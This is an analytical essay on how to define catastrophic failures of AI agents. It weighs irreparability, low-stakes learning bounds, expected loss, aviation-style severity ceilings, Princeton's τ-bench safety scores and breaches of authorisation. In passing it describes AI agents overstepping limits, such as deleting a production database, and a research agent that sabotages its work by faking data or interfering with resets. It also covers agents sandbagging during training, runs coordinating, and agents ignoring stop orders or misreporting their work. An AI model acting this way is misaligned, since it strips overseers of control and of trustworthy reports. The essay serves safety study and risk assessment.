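The agent's task is to earn as much reward as the best policy (a rule for choosing actions) that never makes a catastrophic decision. The probability of a catastrophe is measured separately from the total reward if there is none, so extra reward can't make up for a catastrophe. For example, if a delivery robot could finish its rounds faster by driving in a way that occasionally runs someone over, the time saved wouldn't offset that harm.

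With unlimited access to the oracle, the trainers could search every possible environment before each real episode for one in which the agent causes a catastrophe, add the resulting transcript to the training data with a reward of −1, and repeat until they found none. Because this search is exponentially large, Christiano suggests replacing it with a second AI system that plays the part of the environment and tries to provoke a catastrophe, though he doubts that this would work on its own.

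The oracle should label a transcript catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision in a situation it could fairly be expected to handle. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, explained in a comment on Christiano's post why some such restriction is needed. If the oracle looked only at outcomes and anything could happen in the world, some possible world would end in catastrophe whatever the agent did, and no policy could pass. One must therefore limit what can happen or have the oracle judge the agent's decision too. Shah suspected that judging the decision would mean asking whether the agent could have known that its action would end badly. If a fire destroys the only copy of a database while an agent is updating it, the loss is irreparable, but the agent hasn't failed.

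Christiano's definition doesn't mention repair either. The oracle can reject an episode for any reason, and irreparable harm is only the most obvious one.

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested a similar idea on Atari games, with a person deciding which actions were unacceptable under any circumstances. For about four and a half hours, the person watched an agent learn a game in slow motion and blocked its forbidden moves. A neural network trained on those decisions then took over the blocking. The agents caused no catastrophes in *Pong*, where they had to keep the paddle away from the bottom of the screen, or in *Space Invaders*, where they could not shoot their own barriers. In *Road Runner*, where the agent had to avoid dying on the first level, the method cut deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. With an earlier version of the blocker, the agent learned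 after 16 million frames that it could gain points by letting itself be killed in the top right corner of the screen, where the blocker apparently failed to recognise the danger.

They also trained agents that were heavily penalized for catastrophes but not blocked from causing them. These agents kept causing catastrophes at a low rate. In *Pong*, the agent seemed to forget how bad a catastrophe was and had to cause another to relearn it. This supports the claim that trial and error won't reduce the rate to zero. However, the agents were far cruder than today's, and the harms were events that the researchers had defined as catastrophes and that a restart could undo.

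The human's time was a bigger obstacle than these results suggest, because examples of catastrophes take longer to collect as an agent becomes safer. In *Pong*, the person spent 0.8 seconds on each observation, and one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, so collecting the 120 examples the blocker needed took about four hours. An agent that had already learned to avoid the forbidden zone would attempt a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. Saunders and colleagues calculate that collecting 120 examples at that rate would take 110 days.

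### Mistakes cheap enough to learn from

In 2021 Christiano defined the opposite case, a "low-stakes" setting in which a small number of decisions cannot matter much. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) later built on his three-part definition.

The symbol ρ (rho) is an upper limit on the value that can be lost through any single decision the agent will face. This loss is the difference in value that remains between the best and worst available actions if, after either one, the system behaves exactly as people intend, including making any repairs it can.

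Developers can't retrain the agent after each mistake, so it makes some number of decisions, k, before they can use its behavior to improve it. The product ρk is roughly the most damage the agent can do before they correct it.

Finally, let T be the total number of decisions. The aim is to keep the agent's total shortfall, compared with a system that always acts as intended, within O(ρk√T), or at most some constant times ρk√T. If T grows a hundredfold, this bound grows tenfold, so the average shortfall it allows per decision falls to a tenth. Mathematicians can prove bounds of this kind for well-behaved learning problems. Christiano expects something similar for neural networks, but he has no proof, and his argument assumes that the trainers can measure perfectly how good each decision was.

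Suppose an online shop's agent can refund at most $20 at a time and makes 500 decisions before anyone can correct it. Then ρ is $20, k is 500, and ρk is $10,000. A shop with millions in sales can lose that much, retrain the agent and carry on. The full bound is much looser. With the constant set to 1, it allows an average loss of $10 per decision over a million decisions and $1 over 100 million, though the refund cap already limits each loss to $20. The bound shows that losses shrink with experience, but the $10,000 figure is more useful to a shopkeeper.

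Suppose another agent manages a database and can destroy $5 million of value with one command. If someone reviews every decision immediately afterwards, k is 1 and ρk is still $5 million. The shop can reduce its exposure to $1,000 by reviewing refunds ten times as often, but more frequent review can't reduce the database owner's exposure, because k can't fall below 1 and the first correction comes after the loss. The owner has to reduce ρ or have someone check the command before it runs.

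This definition accounts for irreparability through ρ, which counts only the loss that remains after the best available repair. If the database's owner could restore everything for $20,000, ρ for the deletion would be about $20,000. But the size of the loss still matters. A deleted shopping list may be gone forever without costing anyone a dollar, and for a company worth $50 billion, $5 million might be small relative to the total value at stake, which is Christiano's test. His definition of a grave failure is more demanding than irreparability alone, because the remaining loss must also be large and arrive too fast for correction.

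### Learning from a mentor

An agent that can't learn about irreparable harm by causing it could learn from someone who already knows what to avoid. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) worked out when this is possible. They define a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, including smaller incidents such as a serious medical error or a robotic vehicle crash.

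At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what he or she would do. Each step has a payoff μ, the probability of getting through that step without a catastrophe if none has happened before. The agent tries to maximise the product μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T, its chance of getting through all T steps without a catastrophe. It never sees the payoffs, because in real life people find out whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

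Most learning theory adds payoffs instead of multiplying them. An agent with a payoff of 0.999 at each of 1,000 steps has a total of 999 out of a possible 1,000, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is only 37%. An agent that is perfectly safe at 999 steps and certain to cause a catastrophe at the remaining one also has a total of 999, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe is zero. Because the two totals are equal and nearly perfect, they don't distinguish the agents or show that either is dangerous.

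Plaut and colleagues measure an agent's "regret" as the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. They want both the total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as T grows. Their first theorem is that, in general, no agent can guarantee both. If the agent asks for help increasingly rarely, in some cases its regret approaches 1, which means it will almost certainly cause a catastrophe that its mentor would certainly have avoided.

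An example with invented numbers illustrates their proof. There are 10,000 kinds of situation, each with two possible actions. One action is safe, and the other carries a risk of catastrophe that averages one in 40,000 and is never more than one in 20,000. The mentor always knows which is which, but the agent learns nothing about other kinds of situation from an answer about one. Over a million steps, an agent that has asked about very few kinds will guess wrong about 500,000 times, which leaves it about a four in a million chance of avoiding catastrophe. No single guess is reckless. Although the theory is about single irreparable events, the damage here comes from many tiny risks adding up.

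The solution requires two conditions. First, the mentor's policy must come from a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. The class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension if the situations are also not too concentrated; both are standard measures of how hard a class is to learn. Second, what is safe in one situation must be nearly as safe in a similar one, a condition called "local generalization". If an agent in situation x takes the mentor's action from situation x′, its payoff may differ from that of the mentor's own action in x by at most L‖x − x′‖, where L is a constant and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the situations.

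When both conditions hold, Plaut and colleagues have an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking for help both approach zero. The agent mostly follows a standard learning method, which keeps its mistakes few. It asks for help when it is about to take an action that the mentor has not recommended in any similar situation, which keeps the risk from each mistake small. Without local generalization, any single mistake could be fatal, and they prove that even a simple class of policies would not be enough.

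This result concerns only safety, and an agent might be safe while getting nothing done. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the problem to agents that must also do useful work. It begins with an example called "Heaven or Hell", in which an agent chooses between two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to tell which is which. Trying one is reckless, but refusing to try either might mean giving up the high reward.

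The example also shows a flaw in some older standards of success, under which an agent succeeds if it does as well as it can from wherever it has ended up. An agent in Hell meets that standard, because every action there is equally bad. A manager would make the same mistake by judging a database agent only on its work since the deletion. The 2025 paper instead compares the rewards that the agent and the mentor collect along their own paths from the same starting point. If only the mentor reaches Heaven, the agent's regret is T − 1, the loss of almost everything.

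The proof has three steps. It first converts a learner that is given the right answer every time into one that is given it only when it asks. It then adds the rule about asking in unfamiliar situations, which makes the learner avoid catastrophe. Finally, it shows that a learner guaranteed to avoid catastrophe across all environments of this type will also get nearly as much reward as its mentor. The learner's average shortfall and its rate of asking both approach zero, even though it can't undo its errors and is never reset.

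However, they approach zero very slowly. The number of questions grows in proportion to T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, a million steps would require about 32,000 questions if n is 1, about 530,000 if n is 10, and about 930,000 if n is 100. In the last case, the agent would need help with 93% of its steps and would save little work. The 2025 paper describes its bounds as only barely good enough when n is large, and it suggests giving the agent some prior data so that it doesn't have to learn everything by asking.

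A more troubling assumption is that the agent always recognises an unfamiliar situation, which nobody knows how to ensure. If the PocketOS agent wrongly assumed that its deletion would affect only staging, the dangerous situation looked ordinary to it, and a rule about asking in unfamiliar situations might never have applied. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so an agent whose mentor approves everything could have no regret and still destroy the database.

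### What backups and permissions change

These theorems take as given which actions are irreparable. In practice, that depends on backups and permissions as much as on the act. Suppose the same agent issues the same deletion command at three firms. The first has no backup and loses $5 million. The second restores its data for $20,000. The third gave the agent a login without permission to delete, so the command only returns an error. If irreparable harm draws the line, the agent failed catastrophically only at the first firm, although it did the same thing at all three. Whether PocketOS could reverse its deletion likewise depended on which of Railway's two routes the agent used.

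This is useful to whoever runs the system, who can reduce ρ by buying backups or removing a permission without understanding how the model works. But it makes the view a poor way to judge an agent. If a developer counted only the deletions its customers couldn't reverse, the count would fall whenever they bought better backups, and the developer might think its model had improved. To compare two versions of a model, the developer would need to count the deletions each version attempted.

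People often can't tell at the time whether harm is irreparable. Anyone applying the test to PocketOS on the weekend of the deletion would have had to guess.

The word "irreparable" also needs limits. Read strictly, it covers almost every failure, since nobody can give Crane his Saturday back or supply the car that a renter needed that morning. But if compensation counts as repair, it covers hardly any business loss, because an insurer can put a price on a lost database and pay it. A workable test has to settle how much permanent loss is too much and which losses money cannot make good. The first question is again one of size. The second requires a moral judgement, which is easy to make about a death but not about an archive of family photographs.

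### Repairable errors that nobody repairs

Repairable errors can do as much damage as an irreparable one if they go on long enough. The refund agent's exposure was $10,000 only because somebody could correct it after 500 decisions. Suppose it makes 500 decisions a day, a fault makes each one a wrong $20 refund, and the refunds look reasonable to reviewers. After 500 days, k is 250,000 rather than the 500 the shop assumed, and the shop has lost $5 million, as much as the owner of the database lost in one step.

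Christiano accepts this point. He wrote that even if safeguards made every large change in the world slow and difficult, AI could still do enormous harm through many small changes that people did not understand. *low vs high stakes alignment*, a set of notes on his two settings, puts such harm outside the scope of his catastrophe model and warns that one can't label every bad outcome a catastrophe. An agent could therefore avoid every episode that the oracle rejects and still gradually ruin its principal.

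Buhl and colleagues try to work out how many small errors are too many. They sketch a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. Their system is an agent that does AI research for an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking data. The agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a datacentre with no outside connection. It then sends out something like a research paper, and the company resets the datacentre. To train the agent to be honest, the company has two AI systems debate whether its answers are right and rewards the debaters according to the verdict of a simulated human judge. The debates continue while the agent is in use, and the company keeps retraining it on the results.

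If all this works, at most a fraction ε of the agent's actions are wrong. Let Z be the smallest number of bad actions that could produce an unacceptable outcome, and n the number of actions between resets. The agent will make at most about εn errors on average, and the argument succeeds if the agent is very unlikely to make Z or more. An agent that takes 10,000 actions between resets with an error rate of 0.1% would average 10 errors, which might be tolerable if sabotage takes 30 bad actions but clearly isn't if it takes three.

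Buhl and colleagues count every error as the worst one available, because they have no good way to tell which errors the judge will miss or how much harm those will do. They assume that a hostile and extremely competent system chose each error, so a clumsy mistake in a graph counts as much as a deliberate attempt to mislead. This is pessimistic about each error, but it avoids assuming that small errors will cancel out.

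Measured in utility, their bound becomes O(ρk√T + ρε′T), where ε′ is the error rate that remains after the initial training. The added term grows in proportion to the number of decisions, because retraining can't remove errors that the judge doesn't recognise. If ε′ is 0.1% for the refund agent, that term is $20,000 for every million decisions, however long the agent runs. Christiano's original bound allowed the average loss to fall towards zero only because it assumed a perfect measure of each decision.

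Z also places the two earlier cases on the same scale, and irreparability in a single step looks like one end of it. If neither firm can bear a loss of $5 million, Z is 1 for the database agent and 250,000 for the refund agent. Many real agents would fall between them. For example, an agent that needs three separate approvals to wire money abroad might have a Z of 4.

Buhl and colleagues don't claim that developers could make the whole argument today. Among other gaps, nobody yet knows how to show that an agent isn't deliberately holding back during training. They also say the argument fails by definition when a few actions are enough to cause a disaster, which they expect to be true of the most dangerous superhuman systems. Even in the low-stakes case, an agent could interfere with the resets or spread its sabotage over many papers, each containing technically true but misleading statements.

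### Errors shared by many copies

Two systems with the same average error rate can carry very different risks, depending on whether their errors occur together. Suppose 10,000 firms each use a copy of one model to pay one invoice a day, and each copy has a 0.1% chance of sending $500 to the wrong supplier. The same bank handles all the payments and can reverse up to 29 of them a day before the money is gone. Any single error can then be repaired, but if 30 happen in one day, at least one can't be.

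If the errors are independent, an error by one copy doesn't change the chance that another copy errs. At the other extreme, all the errors come from one shared fault, such as a date format the model misreads. Every copy then makes the error on one day in 1,000, and none does on other days.

| | Independent errors | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average errors per day | 10 | 10 |
| Average amount misdirected per day | $5,000 | $5,000 |
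| Days with 30 or more errors | About 1 in 4 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Errors on the worst day in about three years | About 21 | 10,000 |

If the copies' errors were independent, the bank would be overwhelmed about once in 11,000 years. If the errors all came from a shared fault, it would be overwhelmed about every three years, and the firms would send about $5 million to the wrong suppliers in a day, nearly all of it beyond the bank's capacity to reverse. Real copies would fall somewhere in between, but even a small proportion of shared errors would account for most of the risk. If a shared fault caused only 1% of the errors, it would strike on one day in 100,000, about 40 times as often as independent errors would overwhelm the bank.

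An average error rate doesn't reveal any of this, which is also a problem for the debate safety case. Its calculation needs a probability distribution for the error rate that includes the chance of one fault affecting a whole run. Buhl and colleagues also require that successive runs cannot coordinate, because errors could otherwise accumulate across runs. Resetting the datacentre erases any messages, but they note that runs of the same underlying system might still coordinate by working out what the others would do. Errors can also accumulate without coordination, as with the misread date.

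Christiano's ρk can account for shared faults if k counts the decisions of every copy. If ρ is $500 and a correction takes one day, each firm counts $500 at risk, but the model's supplier should count $5 million across all 10,000 firms. The supplier could reduce this by sending each update to 100 firms a day before the rest. If a fault in the update showed up on that first day, those firms would misdirect at most $50,000 before the supplier could withhold the update from the other 9,900.

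## The view that there is no line, only expected loss

Most failures have no real line like the one at the bank that could reverse only 29 payments a day. An agent working on a database can mislabel a column, lose an hour of entries, lose a week of them or lose everything, with many cases in between. Many engineers think it is a mistake to pick a point on that scale and call everything beyond it catastrophic. They would weigh how bad each failure is together with how likely it is.

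The simplest way to combine the probability of a failure with the size of its loss is to multiply them. The result is the expected loss, which engineers often express in euros per year, according to TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, part of an engineering textbook. Aven (2010) lists expected loss as one of several competing definitions of risk. Another is expected disutility, which measures how badly a loss hurts whoever bears it.

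Suppose a firm can choose between two agents. One has a one-in-a-million chance on each task of destroying a $5 million database, and otherwise makes no mistakes. Its expected loss is $5 per task. The other can't touch the database but makes a $50 mistake in one task out of five, so its expected loss is $10 per task. A firm that ruled out catastrophes and ignored everything else would choose the second agent and, over enough tasks, pay about twice as much for its failures. Drawing a line can also lead a firm to spend $100,000 guarding against a remote disaster when the same sum would have prevented far more damage from everyday errors.

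### Risk as a curve

Kaplan and Garrick, American consultants who analysed the safety of nuclear power, agree in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981) that risk combines probability and damage, but they think multiplying the two is misleading. They start from three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? The answers for each scenario form a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), where sᵢ is the scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ its damage, and the risk is the set of all these triplets.

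They object to defining risk as "probability times consequence" because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance, and prefer "probability *and* consequence". To plot risk, they order the scenarios by damage and calculate, for each amount, the probability of losing at least that much. The example below gives the chance that each of two invented agents causes a loss of a given size in a year.

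| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing exactly $1,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of losing exactly $10,000 | 5% | 15% |
| Chance of losing exactly $1 million | 0.1% | 0 |
| Chance of losing at least $1,000 | 55.1% | 65% |
| Chance of losing at least $10,000 | 5.1% | 15% |
| Chance of losing at least $1 million | 0.1% | 0 |
| Expected loss | $2,000 | $2,000 |

The expected losses are equal, but the curves cross because B is more likely to cost its owner $10,000 and only A can cost $1 million. Kaplan and Garrick say that risks like these can't be ranked by size without a further judgement about how much each loss matters. A utility function can express that judgement and reduce each curve to a single number, though they warn that this loses a great deal of information. They wonder whether it would be better to show people both curves, tell them how much more the safer design costs,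 and ask whether it is worth the money.

Using expected disutility at least meets the objection that this view ignores ruin. Under Bernoulli's formula for the burden of a loss, Agent A's risk is about 1.5 times as burdensome as B's for a firm with $1.25 million in assets. For a firm with billions, the two risks are almost equally burdensome. A small firm therefore has a good reason to avoid A, even without a definition of "catastrophic."

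The probabilities are guesses, so Kaplan and Garrick replace the single curve with a family of curves. An analyst might be 50% confident that the true frequencies lie below one curve and 90% confident that they lie below a higher one. They also add a category for scenarios nobody has thought of. Nothing in that category has happened yet, and an analyst can use Bayes' theorem to estimate how often such scenarios occur from the length of that clean record. A list of PocketOS's risks drawn up in March 2026 might well have omitted what happened in April.

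Risk also depends on what the observer knows. Kaplan and Garrick mention a man in Los Angeles who didn't know there was a rattlesnake in his mailbox and would have said that reaching inside was perfectly safe. Crane was in a similar position with his token.

### Princeton's safety score

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the best-developed attempt to score agents this way. The Princeton group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They measured how consistent the agents were, how well they coped with altered conditions, how well they predicted their own success, and how safe they were. "Safe" here means only that an agent's failures do limited damage.

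The agents worked on two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service. The agent can issue refunds and change bookings, and another program plays the customer. The group used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

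GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, checked each transcript against a list of rules. For the airline, these included verifying the customer's identity, charging the right amount and cancelling only what the customer had asked to cancel. The model also scored the severity of each error from 0 to 10. The group converted these scores into weights of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. If a task contained several violations, only the worst counted.

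Compliance, S_comp, is the share of tasks without a violation. The harm score, S_harm, is 1 minus the average weight across the tasks that did have one, so a higher score means milder violations. The safety score combines them:

Safety = 1 − (1 − S_comp)(1 − S_harm)

The first bracket is the probability of a violation and the second is its average severity, so the safety score is 1 minus an expected loss. Rabanser and colleagues credit Kaplan and Garrick with the idea of multiplying the two, but Kaplan and Garrick had warned against it.

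An agent that commits a high-severity violation (weight 1) in 1% of its tasks scores 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. An agent that commits a low-severity violation (weight 0.25) in 4% of its tasks gets the same score, since 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99. But if, in 100 tasks, the first agent deletes one customer's records and the second gives four customers a wrong answer that a colleague can fix in a minute, hardly anyone would consider them equally bad.

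A defender of expected loss can fairly say that the fault lies in the weights. If the deletion costs $5 million and the wrong answer costs $20, the true ratio is 250,000 to 1, not 4 to 1, and an expected loss in dollars would clearly separate the agents. But adding finer steps below the top weight would still leave a problem, because any error that the judge scores above 8 gets a weight of 1. A wrongly cancelled holiday could therefore count as much as the loss of the airline's whole booking system.

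The conversion also makes errors look milder than the judge rated them. The judge's instructions call a score of 6 to 8 "high" and give the exposure of personal data as an example, but the conversion treats any score above 5.5 and up to 8 as medium. Two tasks in which an agent leaks customers' data therefore count as much as one in which it destroys data.

### What the judge found

Recent models broke the rules much less often than older ones. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives a compliance score of 0.359 for that model, released in March 2024, so it violated a rule in about 64% of runs. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives a score of 0.936 for a model released two years later. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models.

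The evidence on severity is less encouraging. Rabanser and colleagues write that harm scores were generally high, meaning that most violations were low to moderate in severity. But Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which covers both benchmarks, shows harm scores from 0.39 to 0.88, with nine of the 15 below 0.5. A harm score below 0.5 means an average weight above 0.5, which is possible only if the judge gave some violations the top weight. High-severity violations therefore can't be very unusual among violations, though they may still be rare as a share of all tasks, since most tasks had no violation.

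The tracker also contains a real case like the 0.99 tie. The agents ranked fifth and eleventh for overall reliability both have a safety score of 0.98. Their harm scores are 0.71 and 0.44, so the eleventh-ranked agent's violations have nearly twice the average weight. In Princeton's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a table of 13 agents, the agent whose violations were most severe ranks third for safety because it committed so few.

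Small differences in these scores mean very little. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives that model a safety score of 0.968, slightly better than GPT-5.5's 0.962. The compliance figures match four violations in 78 runs for GPT-5.2 and five in 78 for GPT-5.5, so a single run probably accounts for the difference.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may be an unreliable judge, and they leave a comparison with human judges to later work. A transcript is also limited evidence of consequences. It can show that the agent deleted a file, but usually not whether anyone had a copy.

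### Why safety stays out of the average

The group's overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. It leaves safety out because safety violations are "inherently a *tail phenomenon*", meaning that the rare, extreme cases matter most. If an agent behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%, a good consistency score could hide the catastrophes. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat safety as a hard constraint, so no improvement elsewhere can offset a deterioration in it. Christiano kept catastrophes separate from reward for much the same reason. In *New Paper*, a post about an earlier draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say they also left safety out because they were still working out how to measure it.

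This prevents the other three scores from offsetting a low safety score, but the safety score is still an average. The agent that causes a catastrophe in 1% of its tasks gets 0.99 for safety, the same as the agent with four times as many violations, all of them trivial. A hard constraint on the average would therefore accept or reject both agents together.

"Any deterioration" is also a very strict standard for such noisy data. Taken literally, it would stop an airline from replacing GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.5 because safety fell by 0.006, even though the newer model completed 79.5% of the tasks, up from 60.3%, and committed slightly milder violations on average. The airline would do better to set a limit only on high-severity violations and run enough tests to tell whether a model exceeds it.

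### A separate ceiling for each class

Aviation does something close to this. Rabanser and colleagues explain that aircraft certification sorts failures into minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic, and sets a target probability for each class. The target for catastrophic failures is less than one in a billion flight hours. US guidance for large airliners allows about one in 10 million for hazardous failures and one in 100,000 for major ones.

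The permitted probability falls by a factor of 100 with each step up in severity. If a hazardous failure were 100 times as bad as a major one, and a catastrophic failure 100 times as bad again, failures at the maximum permitted probability in each class would carry the same expected loss. The scheme is therefore a coarse form of expected-loss reasoning, but unlike a single total, it stops an aircraft maker from using an excellent record on minor faults to justify a higher risk of a fatal one. Similar limits would distinguish the two agents that tied at 0.99, because high-severity violations in 1% of tasks would be far over any sensible limit, while low-severity violations in 4% might be acceptable.

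It is hard to know whether an agent meets its ceiling. If an agent completes n independent tasks without a catastrophe, a tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. A clean record over 78 runs would be consistent with a rate of nearly 4%. To show a rate below one in a billion, the tester would need about three billion clean tasks, and a new version of the model could make that record obsolete.

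Aircraft engineers estimate failure rates for an aircraft's parts and combine them, rather than flying it for three billion hours before certifying it. A firm could try the same with an agent. Suppose the agent issues a destructive command by mistake in one task in 10,000, a permission check misses one such command in 1,000, and the backup is unusable one time in 100. Multiplying these rates gives one unrecoverable loss in a billion tasks.

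Multiplying the safeguards' failure probabilities is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. PocketOS's own backups did not fail independently, because the deletion that made them necessary also destroyed them. US airliner rules guard against this kind of mistake by requiring that no single failure, however improbable, can cause a catastrophe.

Even the agent's own failure rate is hard to define. Classical reliability engineering measures the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents don't yet fit any part of that definition. People disagree about what counts as a failure, for instance when an agent reaches the right result by an unsafe route. An agent also has no fixed mix of tasks over which to calculate a rate, because, unlike a brake valve, it may meet any website, tool or instruction.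 And the conditions change as other companies update the software around it.

*New Paper* suggests that agents working alone in high-stakes settings would need to succeed on 99.9% to 99.999% of tasks before unreliability stopped mattering. Those figures cover every kind of failure, so they aren't directly comparable with aviation's target for catastrophes. But Rabanser and colleagues expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be about as hard as the last. An agent that caused a catastrophe in one task in 100 would need seven such reductions to reach one in a billion.

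### When a few losses make up most of the total

Expected loss is particularly hard to estimate when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Suppose every failure costs at least $1,000 and the probability that it costs more than x dollars is (1,000/x)^1.1. Half of all failures then cost less than about $1,900, but the average is $11,000. Half of that average comes from failures that cost more than $1 million, although only one failure in 2,000 is that large.

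A firm that has recorded 100 failures of this kind has about a 95% chance of never having seen one above $1 million. If it hasn't, the average loss in its records will typically be about $5,500, half the true figure. Even with careful arithmetic, it may buy far too little insurance. If the exponent were 1 or less, there would be no finite average, and the firm's running average would keep jumping upwards as larger losses occurred. In practice, what a firm owns and owes limits how much it can lose, but its estimate of the average loss then depends heavily on a worst case it has never seen.

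Nobody knows yet whether agents' losses follow such a curve. The public repositories that Wang and colleagues searched over-represent serious failures, so they are a poor basis for fitting one. Princeton's weights cap severity, but the possibility of such a curve is a strong reason not to. A cap makes the average loss easier to estimate by removing the losses that may account for most of it.

Many organisations use a risk matrix instead of calculating expected losses. This is a grid with bands of probability along one side and bands of severity along the other, and each cell has a colour or a rating. A matrix is quick to fill in, and nobody has to claim that a probability is exactly 0.3%. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox made the best-known case against matrices in 2008, and a small example shows two of his objections.

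Suppose the matrix divides probability at 10% a year and loss at $100,000. A risk is green if it is below both thresholds, red if it is above both, and yellow otherwise.

| Risk | Probability per year | Loss | Rating | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent orders the wrong supplies | 11% | $10,000 | Yellow | $1,100 |
| Agent sends a client the wrong contract | 9% | $90,000 | Green | $8,100 |
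| Agent corrupts a month of accounts | 9% | $110,000 | Yellow | $9,900 |
| Agent deletes the main database | 9% | $50 million | Yellow | $4.5 million |

The wrong contract gets a better rating than the wrong supplies, although its expected loss is about seven times as large. Deleting the database gets the same rating as ordering the wrong supplies, although its expected loss is about 4,000 times as large. More bands would reduce these errors but not eliminate them. Cox also showed that when more likely risks tend to be less severe, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than picking at random. That pattern is probably common among agents' failures, since agents make small mistakes more often than they lose databases.

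A risk matrix can still be useful for a first discussion of what might go wrong, if someone then estimates the larger risks properly. Its errors come from dividing continuous quantities into categories, the same practice that defenders of expected loss object to.

### Where the agent stops

Defenders of the expected-loss view still have to draw some lines. Severity may be continuous, but an agent either runs a command or stops and asks, so whoever deploys it has to decide when it should ask.

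Expected loss can at least suggest where to draw the line between acting and asking. If p is the probability that an action is a mistake, L is the loss if it is, and c is the cost of having a person check it, the agent should ask whenever p × L is greater than c, assuming the person always catches the mistake. Suppose a check costs $2. A $20 refund with a 1% chance of being wrong has an expected loss of 20 cents, so the agent should go ahead. A deletion with a one-in-10,000 chance of destroying a $5 million database has an expected loss of $500, so the agent should ask.

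If a check costs c and the agent errs with probability p, checking is worthwhile when an error would lose more than c/p. With a $2 check, that threshold is $20,000 for an agent that errs once in 10,000 actions and $200 for one that errs once in 100. It falls if checking becomes cheaper. So the need to stop checking somewhere doesn't prove that harm has a natural breaking point, or that one threshold would suit every agent.

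Kaplan and Garrick similarly argue that no risk is acceptable in isolation, because nobody would take one without getting something in return. People have to compare their options, and even a small risk is unacceptable if they could easily reduce it. By that standard, it was unacceptable to let a single command delete PocketOS's volume immediately, whatever the data was worth, because Railway already delayed deletions made from its dashboard by 48 hours and could extend that delay to agents.

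Setting the point of intervention still involves a trade-off, as Rabanser and colleagues describe. An agent that asks too often saves people little work and makes them lose trust in its warnings, while one that asks too rarely lets harmful actions through. They suggest that, instead of a fixed threshold, it might work better to vary the threshold with the importance of the task, the reversibility of the action and the risk already accumulated in the session.

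Using a threshold like that requires knowing p for the action being considered, and an agent's own estimate may not help much. Princeton's researchers asked the agents how confident they were that they had succeeded at each task. Given one airline task that it had completed and one that it had failed, GPT-5.5 was more confident about the completed one 72% of the time and GPT-5.2 only 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The agents gave these ratings after the task was over, when any damage would already have been done.

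A deployer who can't trust the estimate of p can instead have the agent ask before every action of a certain type, such as a deletion or a payment to a new supplier. Some of these checks will be unnecessary. If an agent deletes 1,000 temporary files a week, checking each deletion at $2 costs about $100,000 a year, which is a lot for a small firm but only a fiftieth of the value of the $5 million database.

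## The view that the kind of breach draws the line

Suppose a firm requires its agent to ask before every deletion, and the agent deletes a temporary file without asking. The firm loses nothing and saves the $2 that a check would have cost. The failure is trivial whether it is judged by size, permanence or expected loss. Some people would still call it grave, because the agent made a decision that the firm had kept for itself.

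On this view, a failure is catastrophic if the agent did something its principal had forbidden or never authorised, or if it hid what it had done. Doing an authorised job badly is a routine failure, however much harm it causes.

### Why control might matter more than damage

People who delegate work accept some risks and refuse others. A shop that lets an agent answer customers' questions has accepted that some answers will be wrong because it thinks the saving is worth it. If the shop has forbidden the agent to issue refunds, a refund it issues anyway exposes the shop to a risk the shop had refused. A surgeon who removes a healthy appendix during an agreed knee operation wrongs the patient in much the same way, even if the patient never misses it.

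A principal also learns more from a breach than from an ordinary error. Misreading a date shows that the agent's dates need checking. But if the agent deletes records after being ordered to change nothing, the principal learns that a plain order may not stop it, and the principal was probably relying on plain orders for many other things.

I think the best argument this view's defenders could make is that some breaches make an agent harder to correct. Christiano's low-stakes case depends on people being able to correct an agent after some number of decisions, k. An agent that carries on after a command to stop, or misreports its work, makes k larger. Ordinary errors are routine only because somebody can notice and correct them, so a breach that makes this harder makes all the agent's other errors more dangerous, even if it does no damage itself.

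This view also covers attempts. If an agent tries to delete a database and its login lacks the permission, it causes no harm, but it has still tried to do what its principal ruled out.

### What agency law asks of an agent

Lawyers have worked out in detail what it means to overstep. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) draws on the common law of agency, especially the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of US law. Four of an agent's duties matter most here.

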